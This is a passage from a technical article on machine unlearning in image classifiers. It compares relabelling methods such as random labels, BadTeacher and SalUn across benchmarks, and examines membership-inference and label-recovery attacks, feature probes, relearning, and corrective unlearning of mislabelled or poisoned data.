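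The benchmarks disagree about the direction of the errors. In *MU-Bench*, BadTeacher's accuracy on the forgotten CIFAR-100 images fell to chance, while random labels forgot too little. In *Deep Unlearn*, BadTeacher forgot too little and random labels were about right. This is partly because *MU-Bench* rewards low accuracy on the forgotten data, while *Deep Unlearn* rewards closeness to a retrained model. Differences in tuning probably matter more. *MU-Bench* tried four learning rates, which leaves a method close to its default behaviour. *Deep Unlearn* ran 300 trials, which can change that behaviour a lot, and a search that aims at the retrained model's accuracy will usually find settings that come near it. A model owner without a retrained model can't run that search, so the *Deep Unlearn* results are closer to a best case.

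### Published settings on one network

*MUBox* ran 23 methods with the settings from their original papers, without retuning them. Its main results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. It includes BadTeacher and SalUn but not random relabelling, because its "Amnesiac" entry is batch reversal. The first four forget sets contain 1,000 images each, 2% of the training data, and the last contains all 5,000 images of one class.

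| Forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, BadTeacher | Forget accuracy, SalUn | Test accuracy, retrained | Test accuracy, BadTeacher | Test accuracy, SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random images | 90.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 92.93% | 92.42% | 92.64% |
| A fifth of one class | 93.4% | 100% | 100% | 93.03% | 92.53% | 93.13% |
| Images with the lowest loss | 93.1% | 99.4% | 100% | 92.82% | 92.32% | 92.84% |
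| Images with the highest loss | 67.3% | 80.7% | 75.9% | 92.75% | 92.14% | 92.17% |
| One whole class | 0% | 1.5% | 3.5% | 84.15% | 83.68% | 84.33% |

(In the last row, the test set still contains the removed class, so about 90% is the most that a model without that class can reach.)

When the forget set was a whole class, SalUn and BadTeacher removed it almost completely and stayed within half a percentage point of the retrained model's test accuracy. When it was a random set of images, they hardly changed forget accuracy. They lowered it more for the images with the highest loss, which the original model had learned least well. Forget accuracy on these images started at 100% and should have fallen by 32.7 points. SalUn produced about three quarters of that drop and BadTeacher about three fifths.

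When the images to be forgotten were a fifth of one class, the BadTeacher and SalUn models still classified all of them correctly. But an attack that uses the model's confidence classified 100% of those images as unused in training after BadTeacher and 99.3% after SalUn, compared with 13.7% for the retrained model. The finetuning had evidently lowered the models' confidence in the right answer without changing the answer. For the random images, the same attack gave 11.2% for BadTeacher and 15.0% for SalUn, not far from the retrained model's 19.0%.

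A likely reason is the share of each class that was relabelled. If the model treats all aeroplanes alike, relabelling a fifth of them lowers the loss-minimising probability for "aeroplane" only to about 0.8. When the 1,000 images come from all ten classes, only about 2% of each class is relabelled, and confidence can stay high. By the same reasoning, the model also becomes less confident on the retained aeroplanes, which retain accuracy wouldn't show.

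Running times also depend on the settings. BadTeacher was about 250 times faster than retraining in *MUBox* and 9.4 times faster in the CIFAR-100 test above. Part of the gap must come from the different data, but the tuned version in the CIFAR-100 test probably also ran for longer.

### Random labels on a transformer

The most recent of these comparisons is in *Models Designed to Forget* (Laguna, da Silva Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a classifier that keeps information about individual training images in an external memory. The owner can make the classifier forget an image by deleting its entry, but the memory has to be in place before training. The paper compares this classifier with ten methods that change an ordinary trained model, including Amnesiac with random labels but not BadTeacher or SalUn.

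All the ordinary models were small vision transformers. Most methods, Amnesiac among them, finetuned for ten epochs, with a search over learning rates, and the results are averages over three training runs. One dataset was CIFAR-10 and the other was DermaMNIST, about 10,000 photographs of skin conditions in seven classes. The strongest competitor was gradient ascent with retain data, the baseline that *Deep Unlearn* recommends. The average gap covers retain, forget and test accuracy and an attack score:

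| Forget set | Forget accuracy, retrained | Forget accuracy, Amnesiac | Average gap, Amnesiac | Average gap, gradient ascent with retain data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random 10% | 77.57% | 85.67% | 2.89 | 2.71 |
| CIFAR-10, random 2% | 79.60% | 76.97% | 2.45 | 3.05 |
| DermaMNIST, random 10% | 74.86% | 82.00% | 2.93 | 4.87 |
| DermaMNIST, random 2% | 75.71% | 69.76% | 5.44 | 1.61 |

Of the ten methods, Amnesiac came closest to retraining in two of the four tests and was a near-tied second in a third. At least three methods beat it in the fourth. This is a strong showing for a technique from 2020 against much newer ones. In its own paper's tests on ResNet-18, AMUN had less than half the average gap of random labels, but in the first test here its gap was 4.05 points. Laguna and colleagues suggest that methods designed for convolutional networks may not carry over to transformers.

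The direction of Amnesiac's error changed with the size of the forget set. Forget accuracy was seven or eight points too high when a tenth of the data was to be forgotten, and three to six points too low when only 2% was. Settings that suit one deletion request may therefore not suit another of a different size. Perhaps the network could memorise wrong labels more easily for a few images than for thousands.

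These results also come from fairly weak models. The retrained transformer reached only 78% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% or 94% for the ResNet-18 models in other studies. Unlearning took about 760 seconds for the transformer, while retraining it for 100 epochs at about 175 seconds each would take more than 20 times as long.

### How much depends on the starting model

Two original models with the same design and training data can differ because training starts from random weights and shuffles the data. *Deep Unlearn* found that the same unlearning method, with the same settings and forget set, could perform differently on different original models, so it recommends testing each method on several.

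Variation between runs makes some of the rankings unreliable. In the first CIFAR-10 test by Laguna and colleagues, the average gaps of 2.89 and 2.71 have standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.41, so the difference is too small to show which method is better. Other methods are far less stable than random labels. Selective synaptic dampening, which shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, had an average forget accuracy of 78.52% on the small DermaMNIST forget set, close to the retrained model's, but the standard deviation was 30 points, so a single run could have made it look like the best method in the table.

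### Damage close to the forgotten examples

All three relabelling methods kept retain accuracy at 98% or more in the ResNet-18 results above. Accuracy fell mainly on test images, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* helps identify which ones. It compares an unlearned model with the retrained one, example by example, and finds that they differ most on examples that resemble the forget set. This holds for both random labels and gradient ascent, with or without finetuning on retain data.

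The theory uses a simple model with two classes. Each example has a fixed list of features $x$, the model computes a score $\langle\theta,x\rangle$, and a positive score means class 1. There are at least as many features as training examples, so the model can fit every example exactly. At each step, every forgotten example gets a new label, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the retain set plays no part. Let $X_F$ contain the features of the forgotten examples, one per row, and let $z^{F}_t$ be their scores after $t$ steps. For a retained example $x_q$ with starting score $z^{q}_0$, the proposition is

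$$\langle\theta_T,x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_{*},x_q\rangle=(\Gamma-1)\,z^{q}_0+\alpha_q^{\top}\big(z^{F}_T-\Gamma z^{F}_0\big),\qquad \alpha_q=(X_FX_F^{\top})^{-1}X_Fx_q$$

where $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps and $\theta_*$ the retrained ones. The factor $\Gamma$ measures how much weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, has shrunk the model in total. Without weight decay it is 1 and the first term disappears.

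The rest says that a retained example inherits the changes in the forgotten examples' scores, in proportion to how well a combination of their features can reproduce its own. Without weight decay, the argument is short:

1. The gradient for a forgotten example is always a multiple of its features, so finetuning moves the weights only in the directions that those features span.
2. Split $x_q$ into a part that lies in those directions, $X_F^{\top}\alpha_q$, and a part at right angles to them.
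3. Finetuning can't change the score of the second part, while the score of the first part changes along with the forgotten examples' scores.
4. The original and retrained models both fit $x_q$ exactly, so they started out in agreement about it, and the whole change is a departure from retraining.

Suppose finetuning lowers the score of a single forgotten example from 4 to 0, and all feature vectors have length 1. A retained example with a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the forgotten one then loses 3.6 points, and one with a similarity of 0.1 loses 0.4. If both retained examples also started with a score of 4, which is a probability of 0.98, the first one's probability drops to 0.60 and the second one's only to 0.97.

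If training on random labels alone runs to convergence, the expected score of every retained example tends to zero, which means a probability of one half. This training therefore does not produce the retrained model, however long it runs.

Adding the whole retain set with its true labels repairs this for the retained training examples. As weight decay becomes very small, their scores return to the retrained model's. For a new example this need not hold. If we write it as $x_q = X_R^{\top}v_R + X_F^{\top}v_F$, a combination of retained and forgotten features, its final score is

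$$\langle\theta_*,x_q\rangle-\langle\theta_*,X_F^{\top}v_F\rangle$$

The second term is the score the retrained model would have given the part built from forgotten features. The random labels average one half, so the model learns to give that part a score of zero.

This matches the pattern for random labels in the CIFAR-100 test in *Deep Unlearn*, where retain accuracy was 100% but test accuracy was three points lower than after retraining. It suggests that retain accuracy is a poor measure of damage, because finetuning on the retain set repairs the same examples used to calculate it. Test accuracy includes the damage but averages it over all test images. If a method lost 50 points on the 2% of test images most like the forget set, overall test accuracy would fall by only one point.

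The theory doesn't account for the fact that a neural network's features change during finetuning and that most tasks have more than two classes. Its proof also draws labels from both classes, whereas Amnesiac excludes the true label. With two classes, this exclusion would push the forgotten examples' scores past zero to the wrong side, and their neighbours' scores would shift further in the same direction.

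The limited experiments are consistent with this. In a simulation with artificial data, the squared difference in scores grew with similarity to the forgotten example. In a test with handwritten digits, the researchers removed the nines using random labels and no retain data. The digits closest to nine in the network's internal features lost the most accuracy relative to retraining. This version of the method is the most likely to cause damage because nothing in it protects the other digits.

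### A teacher trained on the neighbours

If the wrong target is the cause, more retain data can't fully cure it, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* changes the target instead. The paper approximates the retrained model's predictions for the forgotten images with a small network trained only on similar retained images:

1. Run all the images through the original model and take the features just before the final layer.
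2. Average these features over the forget set.
3. Select the retained images whose features have the highest cosine similarity to that average.
4. Train a small network on the selected images with their true labels.
5. Use its outputs as soft labels for the forget set when finetuning the original model.

In the experiments, the original model had 56 layers and the teacher had 8. BadTeacher's partly trained teacher works on the same principle but learns from a general sample of the retain set. Choosing neighbours instead focuses the small network's limited training on the distinctions that matter for the forgotten images.

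The test removed part of a class from CIFAR-100. It is hard to find a fixed rule for labelling these images, because other images of the class stay in the training data and the retrained model may classify only some of the forgotten images correctly. The local teacher brought the model substantially closer to retraining than random labels did. The improvement was greatest near the forget set, and the usual averages stayed competitive. The single average in step 2 suits a forget set of similar images. A random sample from all classes would need a more elaborate search, with neighbours for each image or group of images.

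### What each method trades away

Class forgetting is easy for all three methods as long as the owner still has the retain set. In *MUBox*, BadTeacher removed two points more of the class and SalUn kept less than one point more test accuracy, but these small differences come from a single class on a single network. *MU-Bench* and *Deep Unlearn* removed only random samples, so none of the four benchmarks compares all three methods on removing a class. Habbati and colleagues found a forget accuracy of zero both with and without SalUn's mask. Accuracy alone is not a good basis for ranking random labels, BadTeacher and SalUn on this task. Comparing accuracy on the remaining classes most similar to the forgotten one would be more useful, but these benchmarks don't report it separately.

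The methods differ more when the data to be forgotten is a random sample. With careful tuning, random labels can match the retrained model's forget accuracy while losing a few points of test accuracy, but they can easily leave forget accuracy too high or too low. SalUn has much the same tradeoff. In *Deep Unlearn* it reached the best accuracy group six times and random labels five, a difference too small to credit to SalUn's mask. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, SalUn did worse than random labels but took only about a third as long. BadTeacher tends to preserve test accuracy but leave forget accuracy too high, at least on image classifiers with tuned or published settings. It had the weakest results of the three in both 2024 benchmarks, and its last place is the only part of the ranking I would expect a new test to reproduce.

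## What can still be detected or recovered

A model can misclassify every forgotten image and still contain the information needed to classify them correctly. Neither accuracy nor the simple membership inference attacks that most papers use can rule this out. Stronger tests check whether an observer can detect that a model has unlearned an image, or whether someone can recover the correct label from the model. Detection doesn't imply recovery, because a model that has over-forgotten an image is easy to detect even if it no longer holds any useful information about that image.

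### A separate attack for each image

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* that the usual attacks make unlearning look more private than it is. Most of these attacks are *population attacks*, which apply one rule to every image. The shadow-model attack that Graves and colleagues ran on Amnesiac relabelling is one. A *per-example attack* uses a separate rule for each image.

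Some images are much easier to classify than others, so a population attack can miss errors that a per-image attack detects. Suppose the forget set contains an ordinary truck and an odd-looking cat. Models trained without them give the correct class a probability of 0.98 for the truck and 0.88 for the cat. After unlearning, the figures are 0.88 for the truck and 0.98 for the cat, so the model has forgotten too much about the truck and too little about the cat. A population attack can only guess, because both cases contain one 0.98 and one 0.88. The average difference from retraining is also zero. A per-image attack compares each probability with the one expected for that image and gets both right.

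U-LiRA is such an attack. Hayes and colleagues built it from LiRA, the "likelihood ratio attack", which tests whether an ordinary model trained on a given example. For an image $x$ with true class $y$, U-LiRA works as follows:

1. Train many models on random parts of the data.
2. Unlearn $x$ from models that trained on it, using the method under test, and collect a second group of models that never trained on it.
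3. For each model, record $\phi = \log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}$, where $p_y$ is the probability it gives the true class. This spreads out probabilities close to 0 or 1.
4. Fit a normal distribution to each group, with mean $\mu_f$ and standard deviation $\sigma_f$ for the models that unlearned $x$, and $\mu_u$ and $\sigma_u$ for those that never saw it.
5. Record the same value, $o$, for the model under attack, and calculate

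$$P(\text{unlearned}) = \frac{\mathcal N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)}{\mathcal N(o;\mu_f,\sigma_f^2)+\mathcal N(o;\mu_u,\sigma_u^2)}$$

Here $\mathcal N$ is the height of the normal curve at $o$. In the example, 0.98 and 0.88 correspond to values of about 4 and 2. If the standard deviations are 0.5 and the model under attack has a value of 2.5 for the truck, the probability that it unlearned the truck is 0.98. The same value for the cat gives a probability of 0.02. With perfect unlearning, the two curves would coincide and the attack would be right half the time.

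Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. From each network they unlearned 40 different sets of 200 images, all from the same class, which produced 10,240 unlearned models. For every image in that class, they had 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never seen it.

Before unlearning, U-LiRA and the best population attack were both more than 78% accurate. After the two most successful unlearning methods, SCRUB and a version of finetuning that pushes many weights to zero, the population attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's, even though the population attack was trained on outputs of the model it was attacking.

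Hayes and colleagues did not test Amnesiac, BadTeacher or SalUn, but some of their findings probably apply to them. A model forgets examples at different speeds, but finetuning stops for all of them at once. In a test with a language model, random strings became harder to detect during the first two epochs, then easier again as the model over-forgot them. They tried leaving each string out of further unlearning once the model's output for it reached the level expected of unseen text. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time, because unlearning the other strings kept changing the model's response to the ones left out.

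Unlearning can also weaken the privacy of the retained examples. After gradient ascent combined with training on the retain set, the attack worked better on nearly 70% of the retained images. Hayes and colleagues think further training on these images makes the model overfit them. Relabelling usually includes the same kind of training, so granting one person's deletion request could slightly weaken other people's privacy.

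Few real attackers could run U-LiRA, since it requires similar training data, knowledge of the unlearning method and a lot of computation. Hayes and colleagues reply that a privacy test should be as close as possible to the worst case. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) describes attacks with more realistic requirements, including U-Leak, which compares the outputs of the original and unlearned models.

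Testers can reduce the computation needed by reusing models. *Deep Unlearn*, for instance, unlearns ten different forget sets from each trained model. Population attacks need less computation and are still useful for comparing methods, since they ranked the methods in a similar order to U-LiRA. But a low U-LiRA score doesn't prove that a method is private. The attack assumes normal distributions, so it can miss a difference if unlearning produces outputs with two peaks, for example.

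### Detecting a forgotten class

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny used a version of U-LiRA to test class forgetting with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column of this table comes from a different attack in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, which checks whether a model that has forgotten cars treats them as trucks:

| Method | U-LiRA accuracy | Cars with a truck-like score |
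|---|---|---|
| *Ideal, or retrained model* | 50% | 90.10% |
| TRW, changing only two layers | 67.72% | – |
| TRW | 71.12% | 83.63% |
| SCRUB | 71.91% | 9.74% |
| Finetuning on the retain set | 72.57% | 76.65% |
| Gradient ascent | 84.47% | 17.14% |
| Random labels | 96.79% | 35.18% |
| SalUn | 97.50% | 6.51% |

The U-LiRA attack could distinguish models unlearned with random labelling or SalUn from retrained models almost every time. A version of TRW, which favours classes similar to the forgotten one, was the hardest to detect, but the attack's accuracy was still far from the 50% expected from guessing. Finetuning on the retain set was also much harder to detect than random labelling or SalUn.

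The attack used only three unlearned and three retrained shadow models, compared with 128 of each per image in the original U-LiRA experiment. It also used statistics for whole classes instead of a separate curve for each image. With three values, an estimate of a standard deviation is typically off by almost half, compared with about 6% for 128 values. Poor estimates usually weaken an attack, so the scores near 97% are still good evidence that the outputs differ from a retrained model's. The scores around 70% are less informative, because a stronger attack might score much higher. The gap of less than one point between random labels and SalUn is too small to rank them.

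In the simpler truck test, the attacker trains a small classifier to separate trucks from the other remaining classes, using only the model's score for "truck", and then applies it to pictures of cars. It classifies 90% of the cars as trucks on retrained models, 35% after random labelling and below 7% after SalUn. Similar gaps appeared when the forgotten class was the digit 8, with 3 as its nearest neighbour, and when it was beavers, which retrained models tend to confuse with shrews.

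A model retrained without cars tends to label them as trucks. Random labels don't favour trucks, so the unlearned model is unusually bad at cars, which is the Streisand effect again. This difference doesn't show that the model still recognises cars, but an attacker who knows how a retrained model labels them could conclude that the unlearned model once trained on cars.

A method that does well on one of the two attacks can do badly on the other. SCRUB scores almost as well as TRW on U-LiRA but nearly as badly as SalUn on the truck test.

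### Detecting random samples

The results are better for random-sample forgetting, as long as the owner still has the retain set. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny tested this using RMIA, a recent attack, with 128 reference models. The table reports the *AUC*, the chance that the attack gives a random forgotten image a higher membership score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 50% means the attack can't tell them apart.

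| Method | 10% removed, with retain data | 10% removed, without | 50% removed, with retain data | 50% removed, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 50.00% | – | 50.01% | – |
| Random labels | 51.33% | 61.85% | 50.78% | 61.99% |
| SalUn | 50.88% | 61.09% | 50.86% | 62.45% |

For comparison, the AUC for images a retrained model had trained on was 64.17% in the 10% test and 69.05% in the 50% test. Random labels and SalUn therefore hid most of the membership signal when finetuning included the retain set. Without the retain set, they hid little of it, which fits those models' 100% forget accuracy.

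These results are compatible with the 97% in class forgetting, because the tasks and attacks differ. RMIA measures how much an image looks like training data. If a model forgets too much about some images and too little about others, the errors can partly cancel in the AUC, as in the truck and cat example. I would want to see U-LiRA results with enough shadow models before calling random-sample relabelling private.

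In *Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2026) ran a LiRA test that shows how much the results depend on the choice of shadow models. They removed four of the 200 classes in Tiny-ImageNet from a vision transformer, then trained 16 shadow models on all the data and 16 without the four classes. The attack was meant to distinguish forgotten training images from test images of the same classes.

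Their own method, LOFT, had an AUC close to 0.5, which they take as a sign of strong privacy. But the retrained model's AUC was close to zero. This is strange, because it had seen neither group of images and should have treated them alike. An AUC of zero also isn't private, since an attacker could reverse every answer.

The shadow models are a more likely explanation than the one Fang and colleagues suggest, which is that the retrained model is less confident about the forgotten training images. Shadow models trained on all the data are especially confident about the images they trained on, so the retrained model's low confidence looks more unusual for those images than for the test images. If so, the score partly measures the shadow models, and 0.5 is not the right target. The distances of random labels and SalUn from 0.5 in the same comparison would then not show how well they had forgotten.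 An older, simpler attack in the same paper gave 0% for random labels, SalUn and the retrained model, so it couldn't distinguish them.

### Recovering the correct labels

*Recalling The Forgotten Class Memberships* (Sui, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether an attacker who has a forgotten image can recover its correct class using only the unlearned model. It treats the model as a *noisy labeller*, a source of labels that are often wrong but still contain useful information. Methods for learning from unreliable labels can then filter out many of the mistakes.

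They tested this with half of the training images from each of five classes as the forget set, and a slightly different selection for the flower dataset. In one version of the attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. In the other, the attacker also has its weights. The last column gives accuracy on test images after the second version:

| Dataset | Method | Forget accuracy, unlearned | After attack, outputs only | After attack, with weights | Test accuracy, with weights |
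|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random labels | 15.3% | 32.8% | 35.1% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SalUn | 11.7% | 61.5% | 99.7% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random labels | 8.6% | 53.7% | 89.8% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SalUn | 22.7% | 35.8% | 94.5% | 56.4% |
| Pets | Random labels | 33.2% | 88.4% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| Pets | SalUn | 12.8% | 71.2% | 94.8% | 84.9% |
| Flowers | Random labels | 15.0% | 56.7% | 98.8% | 91.5% |
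| Flowers | SalUn | 26.7% | 42.9% | 91.5% | 85.7% |

The attack raised forget accuracy in every case, usually by a lot when the weights were available. But this alone doesn't show that the models had kept information about the forgotten images. In the CIFAR and pet tests, half of each affected class stayed in the retain set, so a retrained model would also have classified many of the forgotten images correctly. Sui and colleagues don't report results for a retrained model. Some of what the attack recovered may also be knowledge that the model was supposed to keep but had lost through over-forgetting. On CIFAR-10, for example, SalUn had lowered test accuracy from 83.3% to 48.6%.

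The attack treated forgotten images and test images the same way, without using the true labels of either. After SalUn on CIFAR-100, accuracy with the weights available was 94.5% on the forgotten images and 56.4% on the test images. With random labels, the gap was about 30 points. The five chosen classes may have been easier than average, but that probably can't explain gaps this large, so the weights seem to still contain information specific to the forgotten images.

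Sui and colleagues' results don't consistently support their conclusion that precise unlearning methods, among which they count SalUn, are easier to attack because they leave the rest of the model in better condition. Using only the model's outputs, the attack gained 45 points on CIFAR-100 after unlearning with random labels but only 13 after SalUn. SalUn also lost so much test accuracy on CIFAR-10 that it was hardly precise there.

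The harm such an attack can do depends on the labels. An attacker who already has a picture of a cat learns nothing from the label "cat". But if the image is a medical scan and the label is a diagnosis, recovering the label could reveal something the patient wanted erased.

### Reading the hidden layers

A classifier's last layer turns the values from the layer before it, called *features*, into a score for each class:

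$$z_k = w_k\cdot h(x) + b_k$$

Here $h(x)$ contains the features of image $x$, and $w_k$ and $b_k$ are the last layer's weights and bias for class $k$. An owner could lower $b_k$ for cats by 100 and change nothing else in the network. The model would never answer "cat", so its forget accuracy would be zero, but its features would distinguish cats from dogs as well as before.

Researchers can use a *linear probe* to test whether a network's features still separate the classes after unlearning. They freeze the network, collect its features for a set of labelled images, and train one new linear layer to predict the classes from them. Then they measure that layer's accuracy on other images. High accuracy means that the features still separate the classes, whatever the network's own last layer predicts.

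The result needs to be compared with that of a retrained model, because features learned from other animals also help a model recognise cats. Habbati and colleagues made this comparison in a related five-image test and recovered about 52 percentage points more of the forgotten class from models unlearned with random labelling or SalUn than from a retrained model. Only this difference is evidence that the unlearned models still represent the class, because ordinary generalisation accounts for the rest.

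Fang and colleagues found the main directions in which the features of retained images vary, then checked how well these directions describe the features of the images to be forgotten. In the original model, the directions described both groups about equally well. In a model retrained without whole classes, they described the missing classes much less well, presumably because its training had not required features for telling those images apart. The difference was smaller when the images to be forgotten were chosen at random, since the retain set then contains similar images.

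Fang and colleagues' LOFT method can suppress an answer without erasing the underlying information. It filters the features just before the last layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that someone who obtains both the complete model and the separate filter can restore the original behaviour. They suggest merging the filter into the last layer before releasing the model, but this comes with no formal guarantee.

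### What RULER found in BadTeacher models

*RULER* compares features record by record. Its main tests use small networks on ten tabular datasets, with 1%, 5% or 10% of the records removed at random. The single-teacher version of BadTeacher passed the output tests, but its features still differed from those of retrained models.

The first of RULER's two main measures, $M_2$, uses the cosine similarity between the features that the unlearned and retrained models compute for the same record. It is the average similarity for forgotten records minus the median for retained ones:

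$$M_2 = \operatorname*{mean}_{x\in D_f}\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big) - \operatorname*{median}_{x\in D_r}\cos\big(h_u(x),h_r(x)\big)$$

The subscripts $u$ and $r$ stand for the unlearned and the retrained model. An $M_2$ of zero means that the two models agree as well on forgotten records as on retained ones. For BadTeacher, $M_2$ was significantly below zero at all three sizes, so the models agreed less well on the forgotten records. The paper interprets this as leftover memorisation. But lower similarity by itself could also mean that unlearning had changed how the model processes those records in a way that retraining would not.

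The other four methods in the main comparison, which include gradient ascent and SCRUB, also gave negative values, but these ranged only from about −0.0008 to −0.0047. Some of the gap may arise because $M_2$ subtracts a median from a mean. Suppose five retained records have similarities of 0.999, 0.999, 0.999, 0.999 and 0.989, so their median is 0.999 and their mean is 0.997. If the forgotten records had the same five similarities, $M_2$ would still be −0.002.

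When the paper used means for both groups, the sign changed in five of the twelve combinations of method and forget-set size, and only three remained significant. The paper also reports that independently retrained models can reach a value of zero, which counts against the result being purely an artefact. Still, the evidence for hidden traces is weaker than the significance tests suggest.

The second measure, $M_4$, doesn't require a retrained model. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record according to the unlearned model's features, then ranks that similarity against the same figure for retained records. If forgotten records are as similar to retained records as retained records are to each other, their average rank should be about 0.50. In the paper's interpretation, higher values indicate leftover memorisation, and lower ones indicate that unlearning has pushed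 the forgotten records too far away.

BadTeacher did better than the other four methods on this measure when 1% of the data was removed. It moved the forgotten records furthest from the retained ones, while the other methods still had average ranks of 0.53 to 0.54. But the paper found that retrained models had similar ranks to those four methods. A rank above 0.50 may therefore reflect the structure of the dataset, and BadTeacher's apparent success may mean that its model was less like a retrained one.

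The measure gave a much clearer signal on photographs of faces. The network had learned to classify gender. Before unlearning, the rank for the images of people to be forgotten was 0.94 when they made up 1% of the data. The features evidently grouped pictures of the same person together, although the task didn't require it. None of the methods tested on the faces brought the rank to 0.50. Gradient ascent and finetuning left most of this grouping in place, and SCRUB overshot to 0.24.

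### Relearning a class

Another test is whether a model can relearn a removed class. For many classes that BadTeacher had removed, *Source-Free Class Relearning* raised accuracy from near 0% to between 70% and 98%. It did this without the original training data, so deleting the photographs would not prevent relearning.

As with probes, a retrained model is the right comparison. A network that has learned nine kinds of object can quickly learn a tenth it has never seen from a few labelled examples. Relearning is strong evidence of leftover knowledge only to the extent that it works better on the unlearned model than on a retrained one, or uses no outside information that could teach the model the class. Golatkar and colleagues compared unlearned models with retrained ones in their relearning test, and random labels did badly.

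A model unlearned with BadTeacher may well relearn the forgotten data easily. The loss trains the student to give nearly equal probabilities across classes on the forget set, but has no term for the features. A small change near the output can produce these probabilities while the earlier layers still separate the forgotten class from the others.

### Which features random labels remove

*Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* offers a theoretical reason why the right output may not mean that the right information has gone. Its two-class result for random labels, which assumes no retain data and labels drawn equally from both classes, comes from a symmetry. If the model's score for an image is $s$, and a positive score favours the first class, the average loss is

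$$\tfrac12\log(1+e^{-s})+\tfrac12\log(1+e^{s})$$

Replacing $s$ with $-s$ swaps the two terms, so the loss is the same for both classes. This symmetry puts the minimum at $s=0$, so the true label does not affect where finetuning ends.

Relabelling can bring the score for a forgotten picture to zero and still leave a trace of that picture in the weights. Suppose the score is the sum of two weights, one for a shape common to all cats and one for a watermark that appears only in the forgotten picture. Both features are present at the same strength, and the weights start at 1 and 3, so the score is 4. The gradient lowers both weights equally until the score is zero, which leaves the shape weight at −1 and the watermark weight at 1.

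The model's output now favours no label for the picture, but the model still responds to the watermark, and the cat shape now lowers its score for "cat". A retrained model would have a positive weight for the shape and, if it started from zero, no weight for the watermark. Many combinations of weights produce the same score, so one matching output is weak evidence that the individual weights match.

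Amnesiac and SalUn break the symmetry by excluding the true label from the draw. Retain data also break it, because the true labels of other cats restore the weight for the cat shape. But retain data would not directly remove the weight for the watermark, since no retained picture contains it. The two-class result is therefore more useful for explaining how random labels can fail than for predicting how a large network trained on both the forget and retain sets would behave.

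### When changed outputs are enough

Some owners, however, only need the model to stop giving certain answers. A shop that no longer sells cameras may want its product classifier to stop suggesting that category. A photo service may want to withdraw an offensive label, or a company may want to correct a systematic mistake. If the owner keeps the weights private and nobody is trying to find out what the model once learned, information left in the hidden layers does little harm.

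To remove a class, a model's owner could get the same result as relabelling by deleting the class from the list of possible answers and rescaling the other probabilities. Relabelling is worth the extra work only if it improves the remaining answers.

The RULER paper partly supports the reply, since it found no exploitable risk from the small differences in its tabular models when outsiders could see only the outputs. The risk is greater if the owner provides the features themselves, for example in a service that searches for similar images, or if other people build new models on them.

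Privacy requests are harder to satisfy by changing outputs alone. The attacks on class forgetting needed only the model's outputs, as did one version of the attack by Sui and colleagues. Someone who asks a lender to erase a bankruptcy record may care most about hiding that the record was ever in the training data. The outputs then have to match those of a model that was never trained on the record, because a confident wrong answer could reveal that the record was used. If the owner publishes the weights, matching outputs are not enough, since anyone can examine the features or train the model further.

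## Using relabelling to repair a model trained on corrupted data

Some model owners want to remove training examples because the examples are wrong. Annotators may have labelled cats as ships, or an attacker may have planted doctored pictures on websites that the owner later copied. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) named the repair of a model trained on such data *corrective unlearning*.

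### How repair differs from privacy

People who ask for erasure have usually supplied correct data, so removing it tends to lower accuracy somewhat. Removing corrupted data should raise accuracy, at least on the images the corruption affects. The model's owner doesn't need to hide that the bad examples were in the training set, so membership attacks don't matter here. The repair succeeds if the model predicts the correct class again.

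The owner also rarely finds every bad example. The ones found make up the forget set, and the rest stay in the retain set, so a model retrained from scratch on the retain set would still learn from them. That model is therefore no longer the standard of comparison, as *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also notes. The better standard is a model trained without any of the corrupted examples, which researchers can train because they plant the corruption themselves.

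*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes separate words for the two aims. It uses "untraining" for removing the effect of particular examples, which is what a privacy request needs, and "unlearning" for removing the whole pattern that the examples represent. The two coincide when the forget set contains every instance of the pattern. If the owner has found only some of the poisoned images, a repair method has to generalise from those to the rest.

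### What a random label does to a mislabelled cat

A mislabelled image is a typical case of memorisation. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat labelled "chair". A model can learn to answer "chair" for that picture, but only by training on it. They use an existing memorisation score, which is the probability that a model trained on all the data predicts the recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained without that example. For the cat, the score would be close to 1.

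Suppose a ten-class model has memorised a cat picture labelled "ship". The picture's resemblance to other cats gives the cat class a score of 4, memorisation gives the ship class a score of 8, and the other eight classes score 0. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 0.98 for ship and 0.02 for cat. If unlearning removed only the 8 points due to memorisation, the cat probability would rise to 0.86, so the model has already learned enough from other cats to classify the picture correctly.

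The Amnesiac rule excludes the recorded label, "ship", so the new label is "cat" one time in nine. Otherwise it is another wrong label, such as "frog". If the ten scores can move freely, the score for "frog" rises above the score for "ship" while both are still higher than the score for "cat", so the model's prediction changes from "ship" to "frog" without ever being "cat".

Redrawing the label at every step works better because the probability of "ship" drops below that of "cat", while "cat" stays above the other classes. The model then predicts "cat", though with less and less confidence if training continues. With a uniform soft label, which is roughly what BadTeacher uses, "ship" remains the top prediction.

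In a real network, correctly labelled cat images in the retain set also raise the cat score for any image that looks like one. A random label can weaken the wrong association, but the network learns the correct label mostly from these retained images.

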